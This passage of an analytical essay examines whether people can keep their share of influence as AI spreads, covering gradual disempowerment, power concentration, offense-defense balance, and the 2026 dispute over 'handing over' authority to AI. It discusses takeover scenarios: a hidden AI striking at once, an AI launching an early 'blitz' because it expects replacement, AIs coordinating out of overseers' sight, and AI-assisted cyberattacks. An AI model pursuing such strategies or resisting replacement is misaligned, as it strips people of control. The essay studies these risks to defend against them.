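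The parents still pay the fees and may even own shares in the chain, so counting what people own would not reveal a loss. But the chain's resources now go towards exam results, regardless of what else the parents value. Kulveit and colleagues take this sort of problem more seriously than Christiano, because every AI in such a system could follow its instructions while the system moved away from what people want.

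### Plans that pass one at a time

A judge who applies the retained-influence criterion to one plan at a time can miss this kind of loss. Suppose a hospital wants AI to schedule its operations, a bank wants AI to approve its loans, and a ministry wants AI to draft its regulations. Each plan makes people richer and safer, but they lose half a percent of their remaining share of influence. Forecasts are unlikely to be precise enough to show so small a loss, so the judge approves all three. If people start with 99% of all influence, 200 such plans leave them with about 36%.

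The judge could do better by comparing each plan's result with people's original share and setting a limit on the total loss. With a limit of five percentage points, the judge could approve ten of these plans and would have to reject the eleventh. The judge would need to measure losses as small as half a percent, or apply the limit to large groups of plans.

A limit is harder to keep when many people judge plans separately. Suppose 100 groups of people each hold 0.99% of all influence. A group that hands its decisions to AI gains 0.1 percentage points because it competes better. The other groups lose 0.4 points in total, and the 0.3-point difference goes to AI systems that no person controls. Each group does better by handing over its decisions, whatever the others do. If all 100 do so, each ends with 0.69%, and people's total falls from 99% to 69%.

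All the groups would be better off if they agreed to refuse, so this is one of the contests that Carlsmith thinks an agreement could fix. But Kulveit and colleagues expect that limits on AI will at best delay people's loss of control. Limits cost money, which gives companies a reason to evade them, and a country that accepts the cost may become weaker than one whose people have already lost control.

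The chain of delegates in *Eliciting latent knowledge* doesn't remove this difficulty. Ruth's AI might foresee that a delegate in 2060 will regret the loss, but it can choose only among Ruth's own plans. If she refuses to hand over her decisions while the other 99 groups accept, her share ends at about 0.59% instead of 0.69%.

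## The view that a proportional share is the wrong thing to protect

The harm from people's share of influence falling from 99% to 69% depends on what they want influence for. Someone who cares about the far future would lose almost a third of their say in it, while someone who wants a safe and pleasant life might lose nothing. Others doubt that people would use their influence well, or think too few people hold it already.

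### Influence and what people do with it

In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) distinguishes making survival more likely from improving the futures in which people survive, as two ways to improve the long-run future. By survival he means avoiding both extinction and permanent disempowerment. In his example, people have an 80% chance of survival, and the future that follows is 10% as good as the best they could feasibly reach. Making survival certain would add 2% of the best future's value (20% × 10%), while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72% (80% × 90%), which is 36 times as much.

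The figures are illustrative, though MacAskill says they are close to his own views. Similar arithmetic applies to a share of influence, if value is proportional to both the influence people hold and how well they use it. People would get 9.9% of the available value if they held 99% of all influence and used it a tenth as well as they could, but 12.5% if they held half of it and used it a quarter as well as they could.

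MacAskill expects people to do badly by default because he thinks a great future is a narrow target. He and his co-author Fin Moorhouse compare it to an island that a ship must find. A society that had fixed its worst faults and had plenty of everything people now want could still miss it. MacAskill thinks such a society might be far closer in value to today's world than to the best feasible one. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has a more immediate worry. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he calls it "deeply unclear" whether humanity's institutions are mature enough for the power AI will bring.

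People might do better than these figures suggest by trading with one another. Suppose people with nine tenths of all influence care only about a comfortable life near Earth, and the rest care mostly about distant galaxies. The first group could give up nearly all its claims to the galaxies in return for small favours near Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow that a minority with the right moral view might bring about a very good future through compromises like this. The minority would need some influence to trade with, so the possibility of trade is a reason both to protect people's share and to care who holds it.

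MacAskill also thinks it would be a great mistake to commit now to one vision of the ideal future. He wants the world to reach what he calls viatopia, a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. He suggests that in such a state, extinction and similar disasters would be very unlikely, many futures would still be possible, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully.

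This is close to what Christiano wants from flexible influence, but asks for more. A plan could keep people safe and leave them with 99% of all influence, yet turn them into careless thinkers or let one moral view drive out the rest. MacAskill's argument is a good reason to add conditions to the retained-influence criterion. It doesn't replace the criterion, because no judge can yet measure how close a future comes to the best one. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view is that nobody knows how easily people can improve the futures in which they survive.

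### How people divide the share among themselves

People's total share of influence can also stay at 99% while a few of them take nearly all of it from the rest. Alignment doesn't prevent this, because an AI that tries to do what a dictator wants is aligned with the dictator. Aligned machines could even make a dictatorship more secure by replacing soldiers who might refuse orders.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he worries about dangerous imbalances of power if AI companies become worth $50 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. Davidson, too, rates this danger well above that of everyone gradually losing power.

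An invented example shows how the retained-influence criterion can miss a change in who holds influence. Ten groups of people each start with 9.9% of all influence, and unaligned AI holds the remaining 1%. Plan C slightly reduces every group's share. Plan D leaves people's total share unchanged but gives one group almost all of it.

| | Start | Plan C | Plan D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest group | 9.9% | 9% | 90% |
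| Each of the other nine groups | 9.9% | 9% | 1% |
| All people | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Effective number of groups | 10 | 10 | 1.2 |

The last row adapts a measure that economists use for markets. It equals one divided by the sum of the squares of each group's fraction of the human total. Ten equal groups score 10, and a single group that holds everything scores 1. A judge who looks only at the human total will choose Plan D, even though it leaves nine groups out of ten with about a tenth of what they had.

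The judge could instead insist that every group keep its share, but this would lock in today's inequality. A rule that preserved everyone's share of wealth would forbid a tax that moved money from rich to poor, and it would preserve nothing for people who have no wealth or owe more than they own. These people now have some influence through their votes and their work, though AI may take away their work. Taylor's theorem doesn't help them, because it guarantees nothing to a coalition with less than half of the players.

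Counting only the total allows too much change in how influence is divided among people, while protecting every group's share allows too little. A judge could avoid both problems by setting a minimum and a maximum share for each group. With a minimum of 5% and a maximum of 30%, for example, Plan C would pass, Plan D would fail, and a tax on the richest groups would be acceptable. But someone would have to choose those numbers and decide what counts as a group. The strategy-stealing assumption doesn't help with either choice, because it concerns what groups can do to keep their influence, not whether they deserve it.

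Defenders of a proportional share can reply that people can redistribute influence later as long as they still hold it. Voters can tax the rich and heirs can give fortunes away, while an AI that wants paperclips has no reason to give anything back. This is a good argument for keeping influence in human hands under Plan C, but it is much weaker under Plan D, because a group with 90% of all influence could ignore everyone else's votes.

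OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) presents competition between companies as a protection because it gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Competition may well stop one company from dominating the rest. But it also makes each of the 100 groups in the earlier example hand its decisions to AI, so it can protect people from one another while reducing the influence they hold collectively.

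### Who counts

A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* argued that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. European aristocrats lost power as their countries industrialised, and few people now regret this, partly because many other people's agency also deserved respect. If AI systems have interests that matter morally, people who insist on keeping 99% of all influence may resemble aristocrats defending their privileges.

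This could look very unfair. If a trillion such AI systems shared 1% of all influence and eight billion people shared the other 99%, each person would have about 12,000 times as much influence as each AI.

But the aristocrats lost power to people who certainly had interests of their own, and nobody knows whether AI systems do. People might give up their influence to systems that experience nothing. Also, if influence were shared equally among all minds, an AI could double its entitlement by running a second copy of itself, so the rule would favour the values that Carlsmith compares to locusts.

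Whose interests count is a separate question from who should hold power. Animals can suffer but can't own shares or vote, and people who will be born in 2200 can't hold influence today. Both groups depend on those who do, and people with a large share of influence could use it on their behalf. People with that influence could also give AI systems legal protection against cruelty without giving the systems control of the economy. MacAskill lists the rights of digital beings among the promising areas for work on better futures.

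Waiting for people to reach a considered view would still harm those without power. Until then, AI systems in Christiano, Cotra and Xu's proposal would follow present-day morality, which permits farms that kill tens of billions of animals a year. Christiano estimates that a century's delay would lose almost none of the value of distant galaxies, but no later decision can undo the suffering in the meantime.

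MacAskill and Moorhouse count AI systems as possible members of society, and they say that a society run by AI could reach a near-best future if the systems converged on the right moral view and acted on it. MacAskill wants advanced AI to have good, reflective values of its own as well as being corrigible. On this view, human influence is one of several routes to a good future. But people would have to know that an AI's values were good before they gave up the power to correct it, and nobody can yet be sure that an AI reports its own reasoning truthfully. Keeping influence protects people in case they misjudge an AI's values, even if some AI systems would govern well.

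### A smaller share of a larger total

The commenter also pointed out that individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off when their class lost power, because the economy was growing. People might likewise prefer a small share of an enormous economy to nearly all of a modest one.

Suppose people can choose between owning 99% of a world with 100 units of resources and 5% of a world with 10,000. They would own 99 units in the smaller world and 500 in the larger one. The better choice depends on what they value.

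| What people value | 99% of 100 units | 5% of 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort, which levels off: 1 − e^(−*r*/10) for *r* units | 0.99995 | almost exactly 1 |
| Good lives, one per unit | 99 | 500 |
| Power over what happens in the world | 99% | 5% |

The payoff from comfort has the same shape as Mohseni's. People who want only comfort are nearly as comfortable as possible in either world, so they gain almost nothing from the larger economy. People who want as many good lives as possible do five times better in the world with the larger economy. People who value power over what happens, perhaps because they think self-determination matters in itself, do much worse there.

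The argument so far assumes that whoever holds the other 95% will leave people's property alone. Suppose instead that people could lose everything in the larger world but nothing in the smaller one. Those who want comfort should then refuse the larger world if the chance of ruin is greater than about one in 20,000. Those who want as many good lives as possible should accept it if they have more than about a 20% chance of keeping their 500 units.

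Poor people have more to gain. For someone with 5 units, the comfort payoff is about 0.39, and a fivefold increase to 25 units would raise it to about 0.92. By this formula, that person should accept the larger world even with a 50% chance of ruin. These odds are too crude to guide anyone's life, but they show why a rich person and a poor one could reasonably disagree about the same plan. The calculation also depends on the gains reaching the poor, which would not happen if a few owners kept most of them.

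If the long-run total is nearly fixed, as Christiano thinks, people who hold 99% of all influence will eventually get about twenty times as much as people who hold 5%. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible, and cares about the far future as much as the present, should therefore choose the 99% share, even in a smaller world. A smaller share of a larger total is most attractive to people who are poor now, care mainly about their own lifetimes and have good reason to trust whoever holds the rest.

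### What AI companies promise about human agency

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its AI models to behave, around five values: human agency, faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

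This is mainly a standard for how a model treats the people it deals with. A model could explain every option clearly to a small business owner, who then freely chooses to let AI run the business. If millions of owners made the same informed choice, people's share of influence could still fall.

Anthropic trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight, a spokesperson told the news site Axios (Mills 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). Oversight in this sense lets people stop or correct an AI. It is narrower than a share of influence, because if the economy had come to depend on an AI's work, people could still have the power to switch it off but be unable to do so without unacceptable economic harm.

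### The dispute of November 2026

Ball, now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard in October 2026 about what he calls the AI industry's "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people believe this because they think the change is inevitable, not because they think it is good. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes meeting someone at a large AI company who held this view. He told her that rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome", but that he could see no other once superintelligence arrived, and that he feared extinction more.

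On 25 November, Mills reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing would be irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should prefer once the evidence shows they are safer.

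Mills also collected Amodei's earlier remarks. In February he spoke in favour of handing decisions to AI when lives or safety are at stake, though he has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions. In a 2024 essay he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", perhaps based on human values.

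Executives at other companies had already spoken against a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" and wanted a future in which "all humans have greater agency and empowerment" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future," and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

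Amodei replied on the day of Mills's report that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security." He distinguished an AI that governs people from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. In a second article, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), Mills quotes Amodei's complaint that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

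Amodei's distinction fits flexible influence fairly well. A passenger who chooses where a self-driving car goes has given up the driving but kept control over its purpose. An AI that decides who deserves an income has much more power, and people lose influence to it unless they can change its rules. But the distinction is less helpful when AI takes on many tasks and their effects add up. A government that let AI write its budgets, advise its ministers and assess its results might never formally hand over power, but its ministers could still end up making no real decisions.

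Amodei's denial did not satisfy his critics. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for the attempt to build machines that replace people.

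Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks Amodei's denial is consistent with his other public statements. He considers the original report uncharitable, since people already give AI some decisions whenever they use it. He is more worried that none of the companies has a workable alternative to a handover. As far as he can tell, every plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligence either involves something worse than a handover or would soon fail, and the only exception he knows of is not building it.

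On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and raise those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. Its reason, which applies even to perfectly aligned AI, is that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Christiano's argument, by contrast, requires that people can safely rely on aligned AI that understands far more than they do, because otherwise they cannot keep pace with their rivals.

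The limits would protect people's influence only if every leading company kept to them, because a company that stopped early would fall behind one that continued. On the same day, Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic can make those delays alone, but they are short enough that it would lose little of its lead.

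## Whether a majority can defend what it holds

Christiano expects that people who hold 99% of the world's resources could usually stop a rival AI from doing harm without matching its every move, much as police can catch burglars without committing burglary. Taylor's theorem doesn't support this claim, because it is about matching rivals, not stopping them. Whether he is right depends on how hard it is to defend people, and on whether they notice the threat in time and can act together against it.

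### People are easier to kill than machines

People need clean air, food and good health, while an AI needs chips, electricity and machines to maintain them. An AI could release a plague that harmed no computers. Byrnes says people have no equivalent weapon, because although they could bomb data centres, the AI systems that work for people run on the same kind of hardware.

AI is also vulnerable for as long as it relies on human labour. An AI that killed everyone today would soon stop running, because nobody would be left to operate power stations or make chips. Robots that could do this work would remove that protection. The automation that Kulveit and colleagues fear would therefore make people less necessary to institutions and, at about the same time, leave a hostile AI with less to lose by killing them.

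Human wars are a poor guide to such a conflict because the winners have nearly always needed to live nearby afterwards. An army gains little by poisoning land it wants to settle, but an AI might lose nothing by doing so. Maxwell Tabarrok has argued from historical data that the balance between attack and defence rarely changes. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that the number of deaths in conflicts does not measure that balance.

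Biology is the most worrying case. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay on whether aligned AI could stop a hostile one, rates biology as strongly favouring attackers today, though it calls its ratings speculative. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* quotes Amodei's similar view that "there is an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology", which he thinks future technology might shift. An attacker has to release one pathogen that works, while defenders have to identify it and make and distribute a treatment for billions of people. Filtered air and stored food would help even against a pathogen that nobody had foreseen.

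### How the advantage changes with investment

People with 99% of the world's resources can spend far more on defence than an AI can spend on attack. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that who wins depends on the total amount the two sides spend as well as the ratio between them.

One of their models concerns zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them at random, and the defender finds and fixes *D*. The attacker is then left with, on average, *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* usable flaws. The table shows the results for a system with ten flaws when both sides search equally hard.

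| Flaws each side finds | Chance that the defender missed a given flaw | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

More searching for flaws helps the attacker at first, because when each side has found only a few, they have probably found different ones. It later helps the defender, who eventually finds them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe get the same pattern from a model of a ground invasion, in which a small defending army leaves gaps and a large one fills the whole border. Their example is France's Maginot Line, which did not cover the border with Belgium. Germany went around it in 1940, and France might have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

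The same formula can describe a 99% majority. Suppose a society's software has 10,000 flaws, and defenders find 9,900 of them while a hostile AI finds 100. On average, the AI would find one flaw that the defenders missed, and it has more than a 60% chance of finding at least one. If both sides searched half as hard, it would find about 25 on average. If both searched about 1% harder, it would find almost none. The defenders search 99 times as hard as the AI in all three cases, but they are safe only in the last.

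The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would help defenders. They expect defenders to win in the long run if defenders can find most flaws faster than new software introduces them.

Some contests never reach the stage that favours defence. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting. On average a quarter of the missiles get through, so ten missiles produce 2.5 hits and 100 produce 25. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever fire enough interceptors to form a solid wall, partly because the interceptors would get in one another's way. They leave pathogens for later work, but their reasoning suggests that defence against a pathogen would win only if people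 could protect nearly everyone at once.

Successful defence can also be very expensive. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a strong advantage, since a small arsenal is then enough to keep the peace. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because it takes large arsenals to deter an attack and the wars that still happen are large. A majority in that position might keep its share of influence but spend much of its resources on weapons.

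### What cyberattacks show so far

In computer security, attackers and defenders already use AI against each other on a large scale. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining hacking tools built to test defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The agency said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

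Defenders are finding more flaws as well. Three weeks earlier, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. His example was the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, whose developers fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Horne also warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Both developments fit Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, which predicts that better tools help attackers until defenders have found most of the flaws.

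This evidence is encouraging about present attackers. If they mostly succeed against organisations that neglect the basics, defenders can improve a good deal before they need anything new. By December, however, the NCSC was describing "a major step change" in AI's ability to attack computers, one that affects every organisation's risks (*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, 2026).

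We can learn much less from this evidence about AI that is far stronger than people and has its own goals. The attackers in these cases were mostly people with cheap tools, and their victims could usually recover and learn from the attack. A stronger AI might find flaws that no security guide covers, and people might not get a second chance. The agency can also count only attacks that somebody noticed, so the most capable attackers would be the least likely to appear in its figures.

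Cybersecurity also gives a current example of a strategy that defenders can't simply copy. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) says defenders can't use AI the way attackers can, although AI can still do much for them. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes a stranger's server, but a hospital can't let an agent experiment on its patient records.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds that aligned AI has to obey the law. A security company's AI can protect its clients' computers but may have few legal powers beyond them. An AI working for the police can act only after someone breaks a law, and only in its own country. An army's AI can act abroad, but the other country may treat that as war. But a hostile AI could steal money, take over servers and manipulate people anywhere. Defenders do have some advantages, such as public trust, legal access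 to money and the cooperation of governments.

The essay considers layered defences, in which each layer catches some of what the others miss. If an attack had to get through five independent layers that each stopped 90% of attempts, only one in 100,000 would succeed. But if beating one layer, such as the defence against pathogens, were enough, one attempt in ten would succeed however good the others were. The essay calls this the "single domain theorem". It also concludes that the overall balance is uncertain, so people could face an existential threat even after researchers solve alignment.

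### Rivals that people don't know about

One commenter under Christiano's post argued that an AI with 1% of the world's resources would hide until it could wipe out nearly everyone in one strike. The majority could destroy the AI first, but only if they knew it existed. Another reader replied that the strategy-stealing assumption claims only that people have some equally good strategy, not that copying the strike would work.

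People may well have an equally good strategy, since they could shut down every AI that might be hiding a hostile plan. But they would then lose the systems they rely on to keep up with rivals. A strategy that people can identify only after the strike doesn't help them, so the first commenter seems right about what matters in practice.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a hidden AI takes everything if nobody notices it in time and loses everything if somebody does. People's expected share of the future then equals their chance of noticing, so a 90% chance gives them an expected share of 90%. A larger majority doesn't help unless it also makes them more likely to notice. People who start with 99% of the influence would need a 99% chance of noticing the AI in time to expect a proportional share.

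Garfinkel and Dafoe treat the advantage of striking first as a separate subject, so their results don't settle whether a majority can defend what it holds. A contest could favour defence when both sides are ready and still reward a surprise attack.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* contrasts a patient AI, which works its way into the economy and the armed forces before attacking, with a weaker one that launches a "blitz" during or soon after its development. The weaker AI might attack early because it expects its developers to replace it within months and prefers a small chance of success to none, or because it misjudges its own strength. A blitz could do great harm, but it would be easier to defeat than a patient attack and would warn people about the danger.

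A plan that leaves people with 97% of all influence and lets them inspect every large data centre might be safer than one that leaves them with 99% and no way to see what their rivals are building.

### Coalitions of AIs and coalitions of people

*AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources, and would then have the advantage if they coordinated against people.

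Christiano thinks some AI systems might find it easier than people do to combine, because their goals are simpler to write down. An AI that wants paperclips and another that wants staples can build a joint successor that makes both in an agreed proportion, and hand it everything they own. People who want flexible influence can't do this, because they don't yet know what the successor should want. They have to agree on who will decide later, and how.

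In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano worries that AI systems with 1% of the world's resources could form one very efficient coalition, while people fail to form 99 others like it. Any advantage the AI systems gained would depend on how much more a large coalition achieves than several small ones.

He thinks people have adequate remedies, including a lottery. Suppose 100 people own one unit each, and a project that needs 100 units would double their money. They could pool their units and draw lots for control of the proceeds. Each would have a 1% chance of controlling 200 units, or two units on average. They could also postpone the draw and use the time to grow wiser and to bargain about what the winner should do before anyone knew who it was.

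A lottery like this suits people who value 200 units exactly 200 times as much as one. It is a bad deal for anyone who mainly wants a comfortable life, since 99 of the 100 end up with nothing unless they bargain for something first. It also concentrates influence in one person, which would violate a limit on any group's share.

Christiano's other remedies are closer to ordinary politics. People could divide a joint venture's proceeds fairly and decide separately how to spend them, vote to block some uses, or leave certain decisions to someone they all trust. He expects these arrangements to work much better among people who have similar preferences or at least trust one another not to make threats. They seem least likely to work between rival governments, which may need them most.

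To revolt together, AI systems would have to want to cooperate and be able to trust one another. A commenter on one takeover scenario pointed out that the means of building this trust could also help people. If the systems planned a revolt by email, an overseer could pose as one of them and ask about the plan. If they had a method for verifying one another's intentions, people could use it too. This is a reasonable ground for hope, but people would have to find the channel the systems are using and understand what they say on it.

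### A race to settle space

If people get through these dangers, their share of the far future may still depend on who reaches the stars first. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) studies a case where nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed stars, and colonies with varied aims each decide how to expand. In that case, the fastest travellers dominate the frontier, whatever most colonists would have preferred.

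In Hanson's model, a colony grows at one star and then launches "seeds" towards others, and many seeds perish on the way. If more than one seed per colony survived on average to found a new colony, some colonists could launch a little earlier, with fewer seeds, and pull ahead while still replacing themselves. Competition removes this slack, so at the frontier only one seed per colony survives on average. Colonists there put nearly all their growth into travelling, but Hanson predicts that they leave large regions of unused resources behind them.

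Wei Dai used a smaller model to explain why he doubts that the total is fixed. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each can burn some of its share, and the second galaxy is divided in proportion to the amounts they burn. If both burn a quarter of a galaxy, burning slightly more would use up as much as it gained, so neither wants to change. Each has then burned half of its starting resources and ends with 0.75 of a galaxy. If they had split the second galaxy evenly without racing, each would have ended with a whole galaxy.

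The players in this version are equal, so each keeps half of what is left. The same formula gives a different result if one player starts with 99% of the first galaxy and the other with 1%.

| Amounts in galaxies | Each of two equal players | Majority with 99% | Minority with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns at the start | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Burns in the race | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Wins of the second galaxy | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
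| Ends with | 0.75 | 1.80 | 0.10 |
| Would end with if they divided it in proportion to what they own | 1.00 | 1.98 | 0.02 |

The minority burns everything it has, because it has so little at stake. The majority could do the same and win 99% of the second galaxy, but it would end with only 0.99 galaxies instead of the 1.80 it can get by burning less. So it does not copy the minority, whose share rises from 1% to about 5%. An agreement would avoid the waste but not restore the original shares. The minority would refuse less than the 0.10 galaxies it can get by racing, and the majority would refuse less than 1.80, so the minority would end up with between 5% and 10% of the two galaxies.

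Greenblatt doubts that a race would work like this. As he understands it, a very small fraction of a civilisation's resources could launch an enormous number of probes at close to the maximum speed, so burning more resources would gain almost nothing. Physics supports his point about speed. A probe travelling a million light years at 99.9% of the speed of light arrives about 9,000 years sooner than one travelling at 99%, and needs about three and a half times as much energy. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% more than triples the energy needed and saves only about 900 years.

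Wei Dai replied that racers could use the extra energy for more ships or for warships instead of for speed. He also suggested that probes might be able to travel only a limited distance, perhaps ten times the gap between neighbouring galaxies. If colonists could also convert stars into energy quickly, they would have to race again at each stop.

The number of stops also matters in published work. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's model, in which colonists make many short journeys, with one in which they settle distant places directly. Over many short journeys, competition has many generations to favour colonists who burn more resources. Long journeys use limited resources and involve few generations, so this pressure is much weaker. Wei Dai's toy model assumes that a player who burns twice as much always wins twice as much, which would be wrong if one probe that used few resources were enough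 to claim a galaxy.

Colonists would also have to hold what they had claimed. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in space, and concluded that letting locust-like agents compete freely might lose about 20% of the future's value. This estimate assumes that everything is lost if attack has the advantage and nothing is lost if defence does. Carlsmith is surprised at how often people tell him they are confident that defence wins.

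Even if the commenter is right about defence, a strong defence doesn't protect stars that nobody has reached yet. It also gives everyone more reason to hurry, because arriving first is worth more if the first arrival can hold a star forever. The commenter worried that a race to launch probes would put people who want to reflect first at a disadvantage. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, argues that the kind of colonists who fill the frontier will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

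### The power to enforce limits

Coordination of that kind would have to bind agents who don't want to take part. Carlsmith says the rules might include bans on creating agents with locust-like values and limits on space settlement, population growth, technology and military power. He compares the people enforcing them to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him.

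Carlsmith isn't sure such control is possible. The enforcers would need great foresight, and would have to prevent conflict among themselves and keep their own values from drifting. They would also have to leave room for people to learn and change without restarting the competition they were trying to prevent. An audience member suggested forbidding locusts and letting everyone else compete. Carlsmith agreed that the problem would be easier if only a narrow range of values were dangerous, but he thought people would still have to check the other ways strategy-stealing can fail.

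Carlsmith is also unsure that people should want this control, since they may not get the version they have in mind. Whoever gains the power to stop dangerous competitors might use it to suppress harmless ones, as guilds and monopolies have done, or to build a dictatorship. Even well-meaning enforcers could halt growth and discovery. He still favours some restraint, at least against locusts.

The easier attack is relative to defence, the more power the enforcers need. If defence is strong, they can leave most people alone and watch only for large armies. If one hidden laboratory could kill everyone, they would have to watch every laboratory, and nobody else would be strong enough to stop them if they turned against the people they were protecting.

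## Whether AI serves human goals as well as other goals

Defenders, enforcers and everyone else who wanted to keep a share of influence would do most of their work with AI. Christiano's biggest worry about strategy-stealing is that developers may learn to build AI that pursues some goals very well before they can build AI that pursues human ones. In his extreme case, every capable AI tries to make paperclips. In a milder version, which could be harder to notice, an AI might try to do whatever its owner asks but be far better at raising profits than at making a town healthier.

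### Measuring how well an AI pursues a goal

Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a formal version of this condition in 2020. It uses a measure of optimisation power, meaning how good an AI is at finding actions that serve a given goal. Imagine ranking every action open to the AI by how well it serves the goal, then choosing one at random from the best fraction *q* of the list. The AI's optimisation power is −log₂ *q* bits, where *q* is the fraction at which the random choice does as well on average as the AI. Each extra bit halves *q*, so an AI with one bit of optimisation power does as well as a random choice from the best half of the actions, and an AI with ten bits does as well as a random choice from about the best thousandth.

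Hubinger takes the smallest *q* at which the chooser does at least as well as the AI. That must be a slip, because a chooser with a shorter list does at least as well as one with a longer list. The definition should use the largest such *q*.

A training method here takes a goal and produces an AI that pursues it. Hubinger calls a method compatible with strategy-stealing if the optimisation power of its AIs varies little across the goals people might set. He measures this variation by the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average. Expressing optimisation power in bits puts hard and easy goals on the same scale, since an AI can be in the top thousandth of choosers at curing cancer or at tidying a desk.

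Suppose a method produces 10 bits of optimisation power for profit and 4 bits for public welfare. The AI's business plans are then about as good as the best of 1,024 (2¹⁰) random plans, but its welfare plans are only about as good as the best of 16 (2⁴). Each goal is 3 bits from the average of 7, so the standard deviation is 3 bits. If the method produced 7 bits for both goals, the standard deviation would be zero.

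How much the six-bit gap matters depends on how much better the best plans are than the good ones. If the values of plans are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best sixteenth average about 97 and the best 1,024th almost 100, so the gap hardly matters. But if the average value doubles each time the list shrinks to its best quarter, the welfare plans are worth 4 times as much as an average plan, and the profit plans 32 times as much.

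Hubinger's example is Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google. Pichai presumably wants Google to make money, but he also wants his family to be safe and the world to be in good shape. An AI could sincerely try to do whatever he tells it and still be much better at making money for Google than at serving his other goals. He might then give it a lot of power to make money without realising that they would suffer. Or he might realise this and go ahead anyway, because competitors were using similar systems.

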